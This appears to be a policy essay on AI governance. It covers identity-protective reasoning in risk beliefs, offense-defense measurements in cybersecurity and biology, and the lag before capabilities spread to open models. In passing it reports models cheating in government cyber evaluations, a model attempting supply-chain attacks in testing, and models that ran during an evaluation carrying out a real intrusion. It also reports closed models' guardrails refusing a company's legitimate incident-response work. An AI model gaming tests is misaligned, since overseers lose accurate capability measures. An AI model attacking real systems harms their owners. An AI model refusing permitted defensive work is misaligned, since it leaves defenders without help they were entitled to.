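
The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his co-authors call the mechanism identity-protective cognition. According to *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), it starts when a position on a factual question comes to signal membership of a group. Someone who then reaches an answer the group rejects can lose the trust of friends, their standing in the community or even work. Being wrong about the facts has almost no effect on them, because one citizen's opinion about nuclear waste changes neither the policy nor the danger. So people attend to the evidence that supports their group's answer and find fault with the rest, usually without noticing. Kahan, quoted in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, says they "conform assessment of factual information to some goal collateral to assessing its truth".

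Kahan and colleagues think this is rational for each person but potentially disastrous for everyone, since a democracy whose citizens all reason this way will be slow to agree on facts that affect them all. They also stress that it is rare. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections or whether mobile phones emit harmful radiation, and on such questions people at every level of scientific understanding usually hold views close to what the best evidence supports.

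AI could plausibly join the exceptions. A software developer whose friends all publish their code might face disapproval for concluding that published weights mostly help attackers, as might a researcher at an AI safety organization who concluded that the danger is exaggerated. The argument that errors have no consequences applies less well to a regulator or the head of an AI company, whose mistaken beliefs could do damage, though such people may also have more to lose by disagreeing with their group.

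The relevant groups need not be political parties. In earlier work on the "cultural cognition of risk", Kahan's team placed people on two scales. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, roughly from accepting ranks and authority to wanting equality. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism, roughly from leaving people to fend for themselves to making their welfare a shared responsibility. In most disputes over environmental and technological risks, and over guns, hierarchical individualists oppose egalitarian communitarians. The first group leans Republican and the second Democratic, but people with strong worldviews are often not strong partisans. Kahan and colleagues report finding the same pattern with these scales as with party and ideology, but with larger effects.

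Different forms of centralization might divide people differently on these scales. An individualist could object to licensing as interference in the market. An egalitarian could accept licensing but object to a secret national project run by officials and a few large companies. If so, a survey asking only about party and "AI regulation" could miss a sharp division over who should control AI.

### The same table about skin cream and guns

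Kahan and colleagues ran their numeracy experiment in spring 2013 on 1,111 American adults. They placed each person on a left–right scale that combined party and ideology, and tested their numeracy, which covers both mathematical skill and the habit of using it. Each person then saw one of four versions of a small table and said what it showed. Two versions compared patients given a new cream for skin rashes with untreated patients. The other two compared cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that did not. All four versions used the same numbers, but for each topic the experimenters swapped the column headings in one version to reverse the correct answer.

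*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* explains the difficulty with a table of this kind:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities with a gun ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Most people compare 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, and conclude that the ban increases crime. The correct comparison is between proportions. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of those without one, so the cities with a ban did better.

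In Kahan's experiment, 59% of subjects got their problem wrong. On the skin-cream problem, liberals and conservatives performed alike, and numerate people did much better than others. About 75% of subjects in the top tenth for numeracy solved it, but only 57% of that group solved the gun problem, where their mistakes depended on their politics. In the study's statistical model, highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it favoured the other, compared with 25 points for less numerate partisans.

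High numeracy raised a conservative's chance of a correct answer by 21 percentage points when the data showed that the ban increased crime, and by 3 points when they showed that it reduced crime. For liberals, the gain was 32 points when the data showed a reduction in crime and 11 points when they showed an increase. Kahan and colleagues inferred that numerate people accept the quick, wrong answer when they like it and do the arithmetic when they don't.

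If Kahan and colleagues are right, the usual remedies for public conflict over science would work less well than hoped. Better education would give people better tools for defending their side. Some commentators want to hand decisions to insulated experts because they think the public reasons badly, but that diagnosis would be wrong. Kahan and colleagues argue instead for keeping factual questions from becoming symbols of group identity. This matters for centralized AI governance because one argument for it is that a small expert body would judge the evidence more soberly than the public.

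### What later experiments found

The 20-point difference between the 45-point and 25-point gaps made the study famous, but that estimate was imprecise, give or take 16 points. Later researchers have mostly failed to find the difference. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues review these attempts in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025). They report that people do reliably worse on a politically charged table than on a neutral one, but that the extra bias among numerate people has not replicated, with one possible exception. The failed attempts include *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a large study whose researchers fixed their analysis in advance. Psychologists have also argued over what counts as a failure to replicate. When Ballarini and Sloman reported one, a 2017 guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, disputed whether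 their study, which tested a way to reduce bias, was a convincing replication.

The result in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) is harder to dispute because the study used a large probability sample, which represents Americans better than volunteers from an online panel do, and covered five contentious issues instead of one. People still read a table more accurately when its result suited their politics, but more numerate people were more accurate whether or not they liked the result.

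So skill with numbers probably does help people judge unwelcome evidence, which restores some of the case for expert bodies. But it doesn't show that experts are neutral. The average partisan advantage remained, and members of an expert body drawn mostly from one side could share a bias without any of them noticing.

Partisan misreading also varies by topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people interpreted tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns, symptoms and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate on every topic, even though the parties disagreed bitterly about the pandemic. Brittany Shoots-Reinhard and her colleagues surveyed 1,267 US residents five times between February and July 2020. The partisan gap over Covid-19 was larger among people with higher cognitive ability, according to PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related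 polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability*.

These findings are compatible, because people don't have to misread data to end up with partisan beliefs. Able people may follow politics more closely and learn sooner what their side thinks, or they may read more news from sources that select different facts. AI would probably divide people the same way, since few voters will interpret a table from a biosecurity trial but many will hear about the trial from someone they trust.

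When people do see the data, how it is presented makes some difference. Gustafsson and colleagues gave 974 UK residents either the skin-cream problem or one about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for Islamic extremism in German towns. People again did better when the answer fitted their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation barely reduced this bias, but in a second experiment, putting the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. An agency that publishes trials of dangerous AI capabilities could do the same at almost no cost by stating what percentage of people completed a task with the model and what percentage did so without it.

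### Do partisans just have different priors?

Political outlook predicts what people already believe as well as which group they want to please. A conservative may expect a gun ban to fail for reasons unrelated to fitting in. If a first glance at the table suggests that the ban works, that surprising result gives them a good reason to check their reading. A liberal who expects the ban to work has less reason to look again.

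One of Kahan's own results suggests that prior beliefs can affect people's answers without any group loyalty. People in the middle of the political scale were 26 points more likely to solve the gun problem when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. The researchers had not predicted this, and they suggested that many people of all political views expected such a ban to be ineffective. They had recorded their subjects' politics but not their existing beliefs about gun bans, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two.

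Different priors can even make reasonable people disagree about the quality of the same study. Suppose that two people are waiting for a trial of whether an open-weight model greatly helps novices make a pathogen. Each thinks there is a 70% chance that the trial is sound. A sound trial reports the truth, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. Call the chance that the trial is sound q, and a person's prior probability that the model helps p. If the trial reports that the model does help, Bayes' rule gives:

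P(trial is sound | result) = qp / (qp + (1 − q)/2)

P(model helps | result) = p(1 + q)/2 / (qp + (1 − q)/2)

| | Believer | Doubter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinks the model helps, before the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Thinks the model helps, after the trial | 96% | 59% |
| Thinks the trial is sound, before the result | 70% | 70% |
| Thinks the trial is sound, after the result | 79% | 48% |

The two began with equal trust in the trial, but the doubter now thinks it was probably flawed. An onlooker could easily mistake this for motivated reasoning, even though the doubter has moved 39 points towards the result and the gap between the two has shrunk from 60 points to 37. More good trials would bring them closer.

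Someone protecting an identity would depart from these figures. A researcher could test for this by asking people for p and q, then randomly showing each person one of two opposite results and calculating how far their trust should fall. If people discounted trials with unwelcome results more than the formula allows, and the extra discounting varied with party or professional community, prior beliefs alone would not explain it.

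To test whether identity is the cause, the researcher would also have to vary the claim's social meaning while keeping the evidence fixed. Some participants could read that Democrats and Republicans disagree about open-weight models, while others read nothing about party. This test would be imperfect, because someone who trusts their party's judgment can reasonably treat its position as evidence. Varying whether other people will see the answers would help, since how much an answer can hurt someone's standing depends on who hears it. Paying for accuracy would also help, by discouraging participants who read the data correctly from giving a different answer that their side prefers.

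Stagnaro and colleagues partly addressed this problem by controlling for prior beliefs, and the partisan advantage remained. This is fairly good evidence that something beyond priors contributes to the advantage, but it isn't conclusive. Surveys measure priors imprecisely, and the influence of the priors they miss can look like an effect of party.

### Who updates on evidence

Political psychologists have argued for decades over whether conservatives are the most rigid, whether left and right are equally rigid, or whether the extremes are more rigid than the centre. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought supporters of all three views together to design a shared test. They listed 44 measures of rigidity from the literature but unanimously accepted only one: how far people change a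 belief when they see evidence for it.

The researchers first tested statements and sources on about 2,000 people to find pairs of claims balanced between left and right, and sources that both sides trusted about equally. In one pair, the claims were that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. In two studies in 2022, with a combined 6,181 Americans, participants rated the accuracy of such statements from 0 to 100, read that university research supported them, and rated them again.

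Most people moved towards the evidence. Depending on the topic and study, 54% to 68% rated a statement as more accurate afterwards, and 11% to 25% rated it as less accurate. Liberals moved by an average of 20.4 points in the first study and 14.7 in the second, and conservatives by 17.7 and 12.8. Across both studies, each standard deviation of extra conservatism was associated with about one point less updating, and each standard deviation of extra extremity with 1.0 to 1.5 points less. The adversaries agreed on these figures and on how small the effects were. They still expected supporters of the first two theories to claim the results as a victory, which suggests that even a well-designed test may not settle a dispute among people who agreed to it in advance.

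The main lesson for AI governance is that ordinary partisans will usually shift their views when a source they trust presents evidence, even on a question as charged as whether Donald Trump or Joe Biden is uniquely simple-minded. But the experiment's conditions favored such shifts. People re-rated each statement minutes after seeing the evidence and may have changed their ratings partly to please the researchers. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The main comparison, between liberals and conservatives across all the statements, also could not have detected resistance to unwelcome evidence if it was equally strong on both sides.

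Trust in the source may be the hardest condition to meet for AI. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots tried to correct the misconceptions of 2,144 participants. The chatbots were less persuasive when participants believed the chatbots had a partisan bias. Centralizers should similarly expect to be less persuasive when they cite an AI company's own safety tests to someone who distrusts that company, as should decentralizers who cite a study funded by firms that publish their models' weights.

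### Party and AI risk in 2026

Many Americans worry about AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a survey of 1,800 people in the US, who averaged 5.15 out of 7 on a scale of AI risk perception. The scale's four items covered unemployment, loss of control over our lives, military escalation and existential threats. The same people felt far warmer towards their own political side than towards the other, by 47 points on average.

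An average can hide a partisan gap, though. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.32, and a one-point gap between two equal-sized parties would account for only about a seventh of the variance. A 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters could also hide a gap. In that poll, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If voters were split about evenly between two parties, at least about 40% of each party must have agreed, but support could have been as uneven as 100% in one and 40% in the other.

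Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a separate question, whether information changes these beliefs, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys, which asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of them raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest did not change it.

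How far people moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, the groups had similar estimates, so familiarity alone had not pushed people towards either side. The pattern could mean that the arguments were new to some people and old to others, or that people who had already committed themselves had hardened in their opinions. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers.

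The study has other weaknesses. It had no control group, the speaker was a co-author, and people who had just heard him may have felt pressure to agree, although their answers were anonymous. The audience was also unusual, with an average estimate before the talk about three times the 16.2% average among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares did not ask about party or ideology, and an audience from around Harvard probably included few conservatives anyway.

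Audiences at debates about AI risk tend to describe themselves as persuadable. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a forum post about the Munk Debate on AI, reports that 67% of the audience initially agreed that AI is an existential threat, and that 92% said the debate could change their minds. People may overstate their openness, but so many would be unlikely to say this if the audience were mostly committed partisans.

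None of these questions were about who should control AI, and people who are equally worried about AI can disagree about that. In Congress, at least, support for central control has not split neatly along party lines, since a Democrat and a Republican jointly introduced the bill for compulsory reviews. That could change quickly if party leaders took opposite sides on open-weight models or a state-run project, because many voters probably have no settled view on either.

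### Signs that identity is hardening the dispute

The clearest warning would be a wider partisan gap on factual questions among better-informed people. A survey could test for this by asking questions whose answers can be checked against evidence, such as how many months open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, or whether a given trial found that a model helped novices. It would also need a short quiz on AI and measures of party, worldview and professional community. If the gap between Democrats and Republicans were 5 points among people who did badly on the quiz and 40 points among those who did well, knowledge would not be bringing the sides together. The Covid-19 panel is a good model because it began in February 2020, before opinions had settled. A panel on open weights would be most useful if it started before the parties took clear positions.

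Identity still might not be the cause of such a gap, because well-informed people on each side may have read different evidence. The experiments on trust in trial results would help to distinguish between these explanations, and so would the timing of changes in the gap. If the partisan gap widened just after a prominent politician took a position, in a month with no new evidence about AI, differences in what people had read would be a poor explanation for the change.

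Beliefs about unrelated facts might also become correlated. Whether open weights help attackers, whether federal agencies are competent and whether China could catch up without American chips are largely separate questions, so someone following the evidence could easily agree with centralizers on one and decentralizers on another. If almost nobody did, group loyalty would be a likely reason, though general trust or distrust of government could explain some of the correlation.

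People can also imagine a partisan divide before one exists. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it, and answered again after a conversation with an AI system. Challenging their expectations reduced polarization. Asking the same questions about AI licensing or open weights would show whether people overestimate the partisan gap on those issues. If they do, publishing the real figures would be an easy way to keep the issues from becoming markers of party identity.

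## Measurements of whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Both camps rely on claims about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Researchers have measured AI's skill at attacking fairly well, but they have barely measured its net effect. In cybersecurity, models became much better at attacking during 2026, while the number of software flaws that attackers exploit grew slowly. In biology, the largest trial found little or no benefit for novices, but it used models from mid-2025.

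### A definition that someone could measure

In international relations, the offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the term for the damage attacks do, their difficulty, and the stability of relations between rivals. Someone deciding who should have access to an AI model needs a more specific measure, which is how much expected harm changes when attackers and defenders get the same access. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, so it includes rare catastrophes.

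Write H(A, D) for the expected harm when attackers have abilities A and defenders have abilities D. Let 0 mark their abilities without the model and 1 their abilities with it. Then:

ΔH = H(A₁, D₁) − H(A₀, D₀)

If ΔH is positive, shared access helps attackers more. Another way to write it is:

ΔH = (harm the model adds if only attackers have it) − (harm defenders then prevent by having it too)

A test of attack skill, such as asking a model to break into a simulated network, is evidence only about the harm AI adds. A model could double attackers' success against today's defences and still reduce harm overall if defenders used it to fix most of the vulnerabilities.

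*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* questions the usefulness of asking which side the balance favours, since the aim is to push it towards defence either way. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing which security tools to build. But publishing a model's weights strengthens both attackers and defenders, so anyone deciding whether to publish them needs at least a guess at the sign of ΔH. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) left developing measurable indicators to future research, and most of that work still seems undone.

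### Why the balance can change with scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides' resources grow together. One of their models concerns "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose that a system contains N flaws, that the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and that the defender's is enough to find D. If the two search independently, the expected number of zero days is:

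E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

This multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the fraction that the defender has missed. For a system with 100 flaws, it gives:

| Flaws the attacker finds | Zero days if the defender finds as many | Zero days if the defender finds only 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 80 | 16 | 72 |
| 90 | 9 | 81 |

When both sides search only a little for flaws, the attacker mostly finds ones that the defender has missed, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, more searching by both helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in land invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can cover the whole front. They doubt that it applies to missile defence.

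The right-hand column shows what happens when only attackers improve, which is roughly what a test of attack skill measures. It may also describe organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the scaling argument assumes companies will invest in defence, and that attackers gain if they don't.

The model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, though developers do so constantly. It counts a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but someone still has to write a patch and every user has to install it. Its assumption that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated may be too pessimistic about defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than human experts do, which would help defenders. If so, attackers and defenders using the same open-weight model would probably find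 many of the same flaws, and defenders would benefit as long as they searched first and patched quickly.

Centralizers and decentralizers could both accept this model and still disagree about where we are on the curve. The model also shows how much a head start helps defenders. If defenders get an AI model first and find 50 flaws while attackers still find 10, the number of zero days falls from 9 to 5. If attackers then catch up and find 50 too, it rises to 25, unless defenders have reached 90 by then, which would keep it at 5. So restricting an AI model improves safety in the long run only if defenders use the time to find more flaws.

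### What tests of attack skill found in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models by having them attack simulated company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

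AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete on their own 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its previous estimate of every 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI does not know whether this is a lasting acceleration.

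These networks are much easier targets than well-protected real ones. They are small and undefended, the model starts with access to them, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In the notation above, the simulations measure what attackers can do when D is close to zero. AISI's July summary also reports cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and that cheating could inflate the scores. But AISI caps how much computing a model may use, which understates what the model can do.

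The same skills are useful for defence. Over two weeks, AISI's staff used several leading models to search a test version of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. AISI reported that they found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The exercise did not compare defenders' gains with what attackers would get from the same models.

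On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

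OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on expert-led tests, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on an outside evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. These results are evidence of a big increase in skill, but less clear evidence that Astra can defeat the best defences.

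The rating describes what Astra could do in an attacker's hands, so by itself it doesn't establish the sign of ΔH. But it did lead OpenAI to give a small group of testers Astra's advanced cyber functions first, with more defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expects its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they could stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. This is a private form of centralization in which the defenders OpenAI selects get access before the others.

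### How fast people exploit and patch flaws

Data on real attacks come closer to measuring ΔH, because both sides can use AI. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 software flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all published flaws (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*).

This is weaker evidence for defenders than it seems. Researchers who find a flaw with AI often publish it and credit the tool. An attacker who finds one with AI keeps quiet, so if the flaw enters the data at all, it probably has no AI label. The 1.3% therefore shows that flaws researchers find with AI are about as likely as others to attract attackers, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps attackers. With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be as low as 0.8% or as high as 2.2%. CyberScoop also notes that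 none of the main flaw-hunting models was running for the whole six months.

The totals are more useful because they include attacks that AI made possible. The number of flaws with evidence of exploitation rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45%, according to The Next Web. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, presumably over the same half of each year. So there is no sign yet of a surge in quick attacks. But the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*.

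Patching has not kept up with discovery. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix software flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, and only 97 (6%) had a confirmed patch, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Resilient Cyber reported that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 high-severity or critical flaws, taking two weeks on average, and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Of more than 23,000 findings, 126 led to published entries and one to a confirmed attack, according to Joos (2026). The low number of attacks is encouraging, but attackers may not know about most of these flaws yet.

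Once a patch exists, users have to install it. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, summarized in Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, the median time to patch has grown to 43 days. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited ones, down from 38% a year earlier. The 43-day median doesn't show that defenders are ahead of attackers, whose median time to exploit is 80 days, because the two figures cover different sets of flaws. Attackers had also exploited about 23% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list by the day each flaw was published, when even a quick patch may come too late.

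AI does not yet seem to have caused a surge in exploited flaws, but it has greatly increased the number waiting for a fix. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a realistic D would count only the flaws that people have fixed. By that measure, defenders are probably still far from the point where more searching by both sides would help them.

### What Hugging Face did in July 2026

Brookings used the July breach at Hugging Face in its case for open-weight models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports only part of the popular story that the company had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed American models refused to help.

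Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion. Staff tried to use closed models to reconstruct the attacker's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' guardrails blocked their requests. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

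Fortune (2026) reported on 20 July that Hugging Face had used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, which doesn't match this account. Hugging Face also doesn't credit the model with closing the flaw, removing the attacker or replacing the credentials. Saying that Hugging Face "had to" use it is too strong, since people could apparently have done the analysis more slowly. But closed models did refuse "a large part of that work", and Fortune later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

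OpenAI's models carried out the attack during what OpenAI (2026) called a model evaluation. OpenAI believes the safeguards it uses in its public products would have prevented the attack. So the attacking models apparently ran without those safeguards, while the defenders' models had theirs switched on. Because of this unequal access, the attack can't show what would happen if both sides had the same model.

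This case disproves the claims that guardrails never get in a defender's way and that keeping weights closed is enough to contain a dangerous model. But a single case can't show how often guardrails obstruct defenders or closed weights fail to contain a model. Attackers stopped by guardrails don't publish incident reports, so nobody outside the AI companies can compare their number with the number of defenders turned away. The companies could publish both figures from their own records.

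Hugging Face also has an interest in the outcome, since it hosts open-weight models and signed the July letter. But it wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines, because even if a closed provider unlocked its model, they would still have to send it their sensitive data.

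### A randomized trial in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused. This trial is the closest real equivalent of the one Ana and Ben were waiting for. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

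The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, which 68.8% completed, against 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them.

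The trial had too few successes to settle much. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rates they saw, the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step, which suggests that AI gave a modest benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

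This is good evidence against a very large benefit for novices using mid-2025 models, and Ben would be right to feel somewhat reassured. But nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because people are getting better at using AI. Trained biologists might gain more than novices, because they can spot a model's mistakes.

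### How much biological defence would have to improve

The trial measured only the attackers' side of ΔH. The worry Amodei expressed in Anthropic's July reply depends as much on how many years defence would take. The response to Covid-19 partly supports him. Regulators authorized the first vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but making and distributing billions of doses took much longer, and AI may not speed up those stages much.

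Software is different, because a patch is easy to copy. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, since flaws are hard to keep secret and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them. Publishing a pathogen's weaknesses doesn't produce a treatment in the same way. Even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which would undermine the usual case for giving defenders better models. But these are arguments, not measurements, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites only one study for its statement that biology currently favours offence.

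Suppose AI multiplies the chance that an attack succeeds by u and helps defenders reduce the harm from each successful attack by a fraction r. If the number of attempts stays the same, AI multiplies expected harm by u(1 − r), so defenders fully offset the attackers' gain when r = 1 − 1/u.

| Attackers' gain (u) | Cut in harm that would offset it (r) |
| --- | --- |
| 1.42 (Hong and colleagues' best estimate) | 30% |
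| 2.62 (top of their interval) | 62% |
| 5 | 80% |

If Amodei is right that defence will be slow, r will be close to zero for the first years, and any real gain for attackers will add to the expected harm. But if u is only 1.4 and very few people try to make a pandemic virus, the added harm might still be small enough to accept. Pre-release tests could improve the estimate of u but would help little in estimating r, which depends on factories, regulators and hospitals.

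### Results that should change minds

The thresholds in this table are judgments, but naming them in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

| Field | Should move centralizers towards wider access | Should move decentralizers towards tighter control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on defended simulated networks succeed at least a quarter less often when both sides have the model than when neither does. | They succeed at least a quarter more often. |
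| Biology | A trial with current models rules out more than a 1.5-fold gain for novices and for people with some training. | A trial finds at least a threefold gain for either group, with an interval that excludes anything below 1.5. |

The cybersecurity experiment needs four versions, in which the model is available to neither side, only the attacker, only the defender, or both. AISI plans to build defended simulations, so it could run the experiment before anyone published the model's weights. If attacks succeeded 40% of the time when neither side had the model, the threshold would be 30% for centralizers and 50% for decentralizers. Telling these rates apart reliably would take about 400 runs of each version, far more than the 10 attempts that AISI usually reports.

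Simulated defenders may patch more diligently than real ones, so real data would have to confirm the result. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication would be a good check, because it has stayed near 200 for three years while the number of published flaws has grown. If that number passed 400 within a year of an open release of a model as capable as Astra, decentralizers should accept that attackers were gaining faster. If it stayed below 250 and organisations fixed at least 40% of known exploited flaws, centralizers should worry less. They could reasonably object that nobody can undo the release if it helps attackers more, which is a reason to start with simulations.

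The biology thresholds come from the calculation above. Defenders could offset a 1.5-fold gain by reducing harm by a third, but would need to reduce it by two-thirds to offset a threefold gain, which is implausible if defence takes years. A threefold gain would also lie outside Hong and colleagues' interval, so it would suggest that models had become more dangerous since mid-2025.

If as few people succeeded as in Hong and colleagues' trial, ruling out a 1.5-fold gain from AI would take about 1,350 people in each group, even if AI made no difference. If a longer trial let a quarter of the internet group succeed, about 290 people in each group would be enough.

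A general-purpose model gives people both kinds of skill, and it could help attackers more in one field and defenders more in the other. In that case, developers might remove biological data from a model's training before publishing it. AISI tested this safeguard on open-weight protein models and found it effective, but it may not last if someone trains the model further.

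## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability appearing at a leading developer and becoming widely available. It affects how long a head start helps defenders, and how long a rule about who may hold the most capable AI works before someone outside its reach builds something as good. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag between three and eight months, depending on the test, and both sides of the dispute can cite that range. The lag does not measure who owns the computers that train and run the models. Amodei thinks this ownership concentrates power whether or not developers publish their weights.

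### Matching dates at equal scores

Because anyone can download an open-weight model, researchers usually measure the lag by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the simplest formula:

gap = D − T

An open model's lag behind closed models is the time between the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high and the open model's release. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach that level, 3.4 months earlier.

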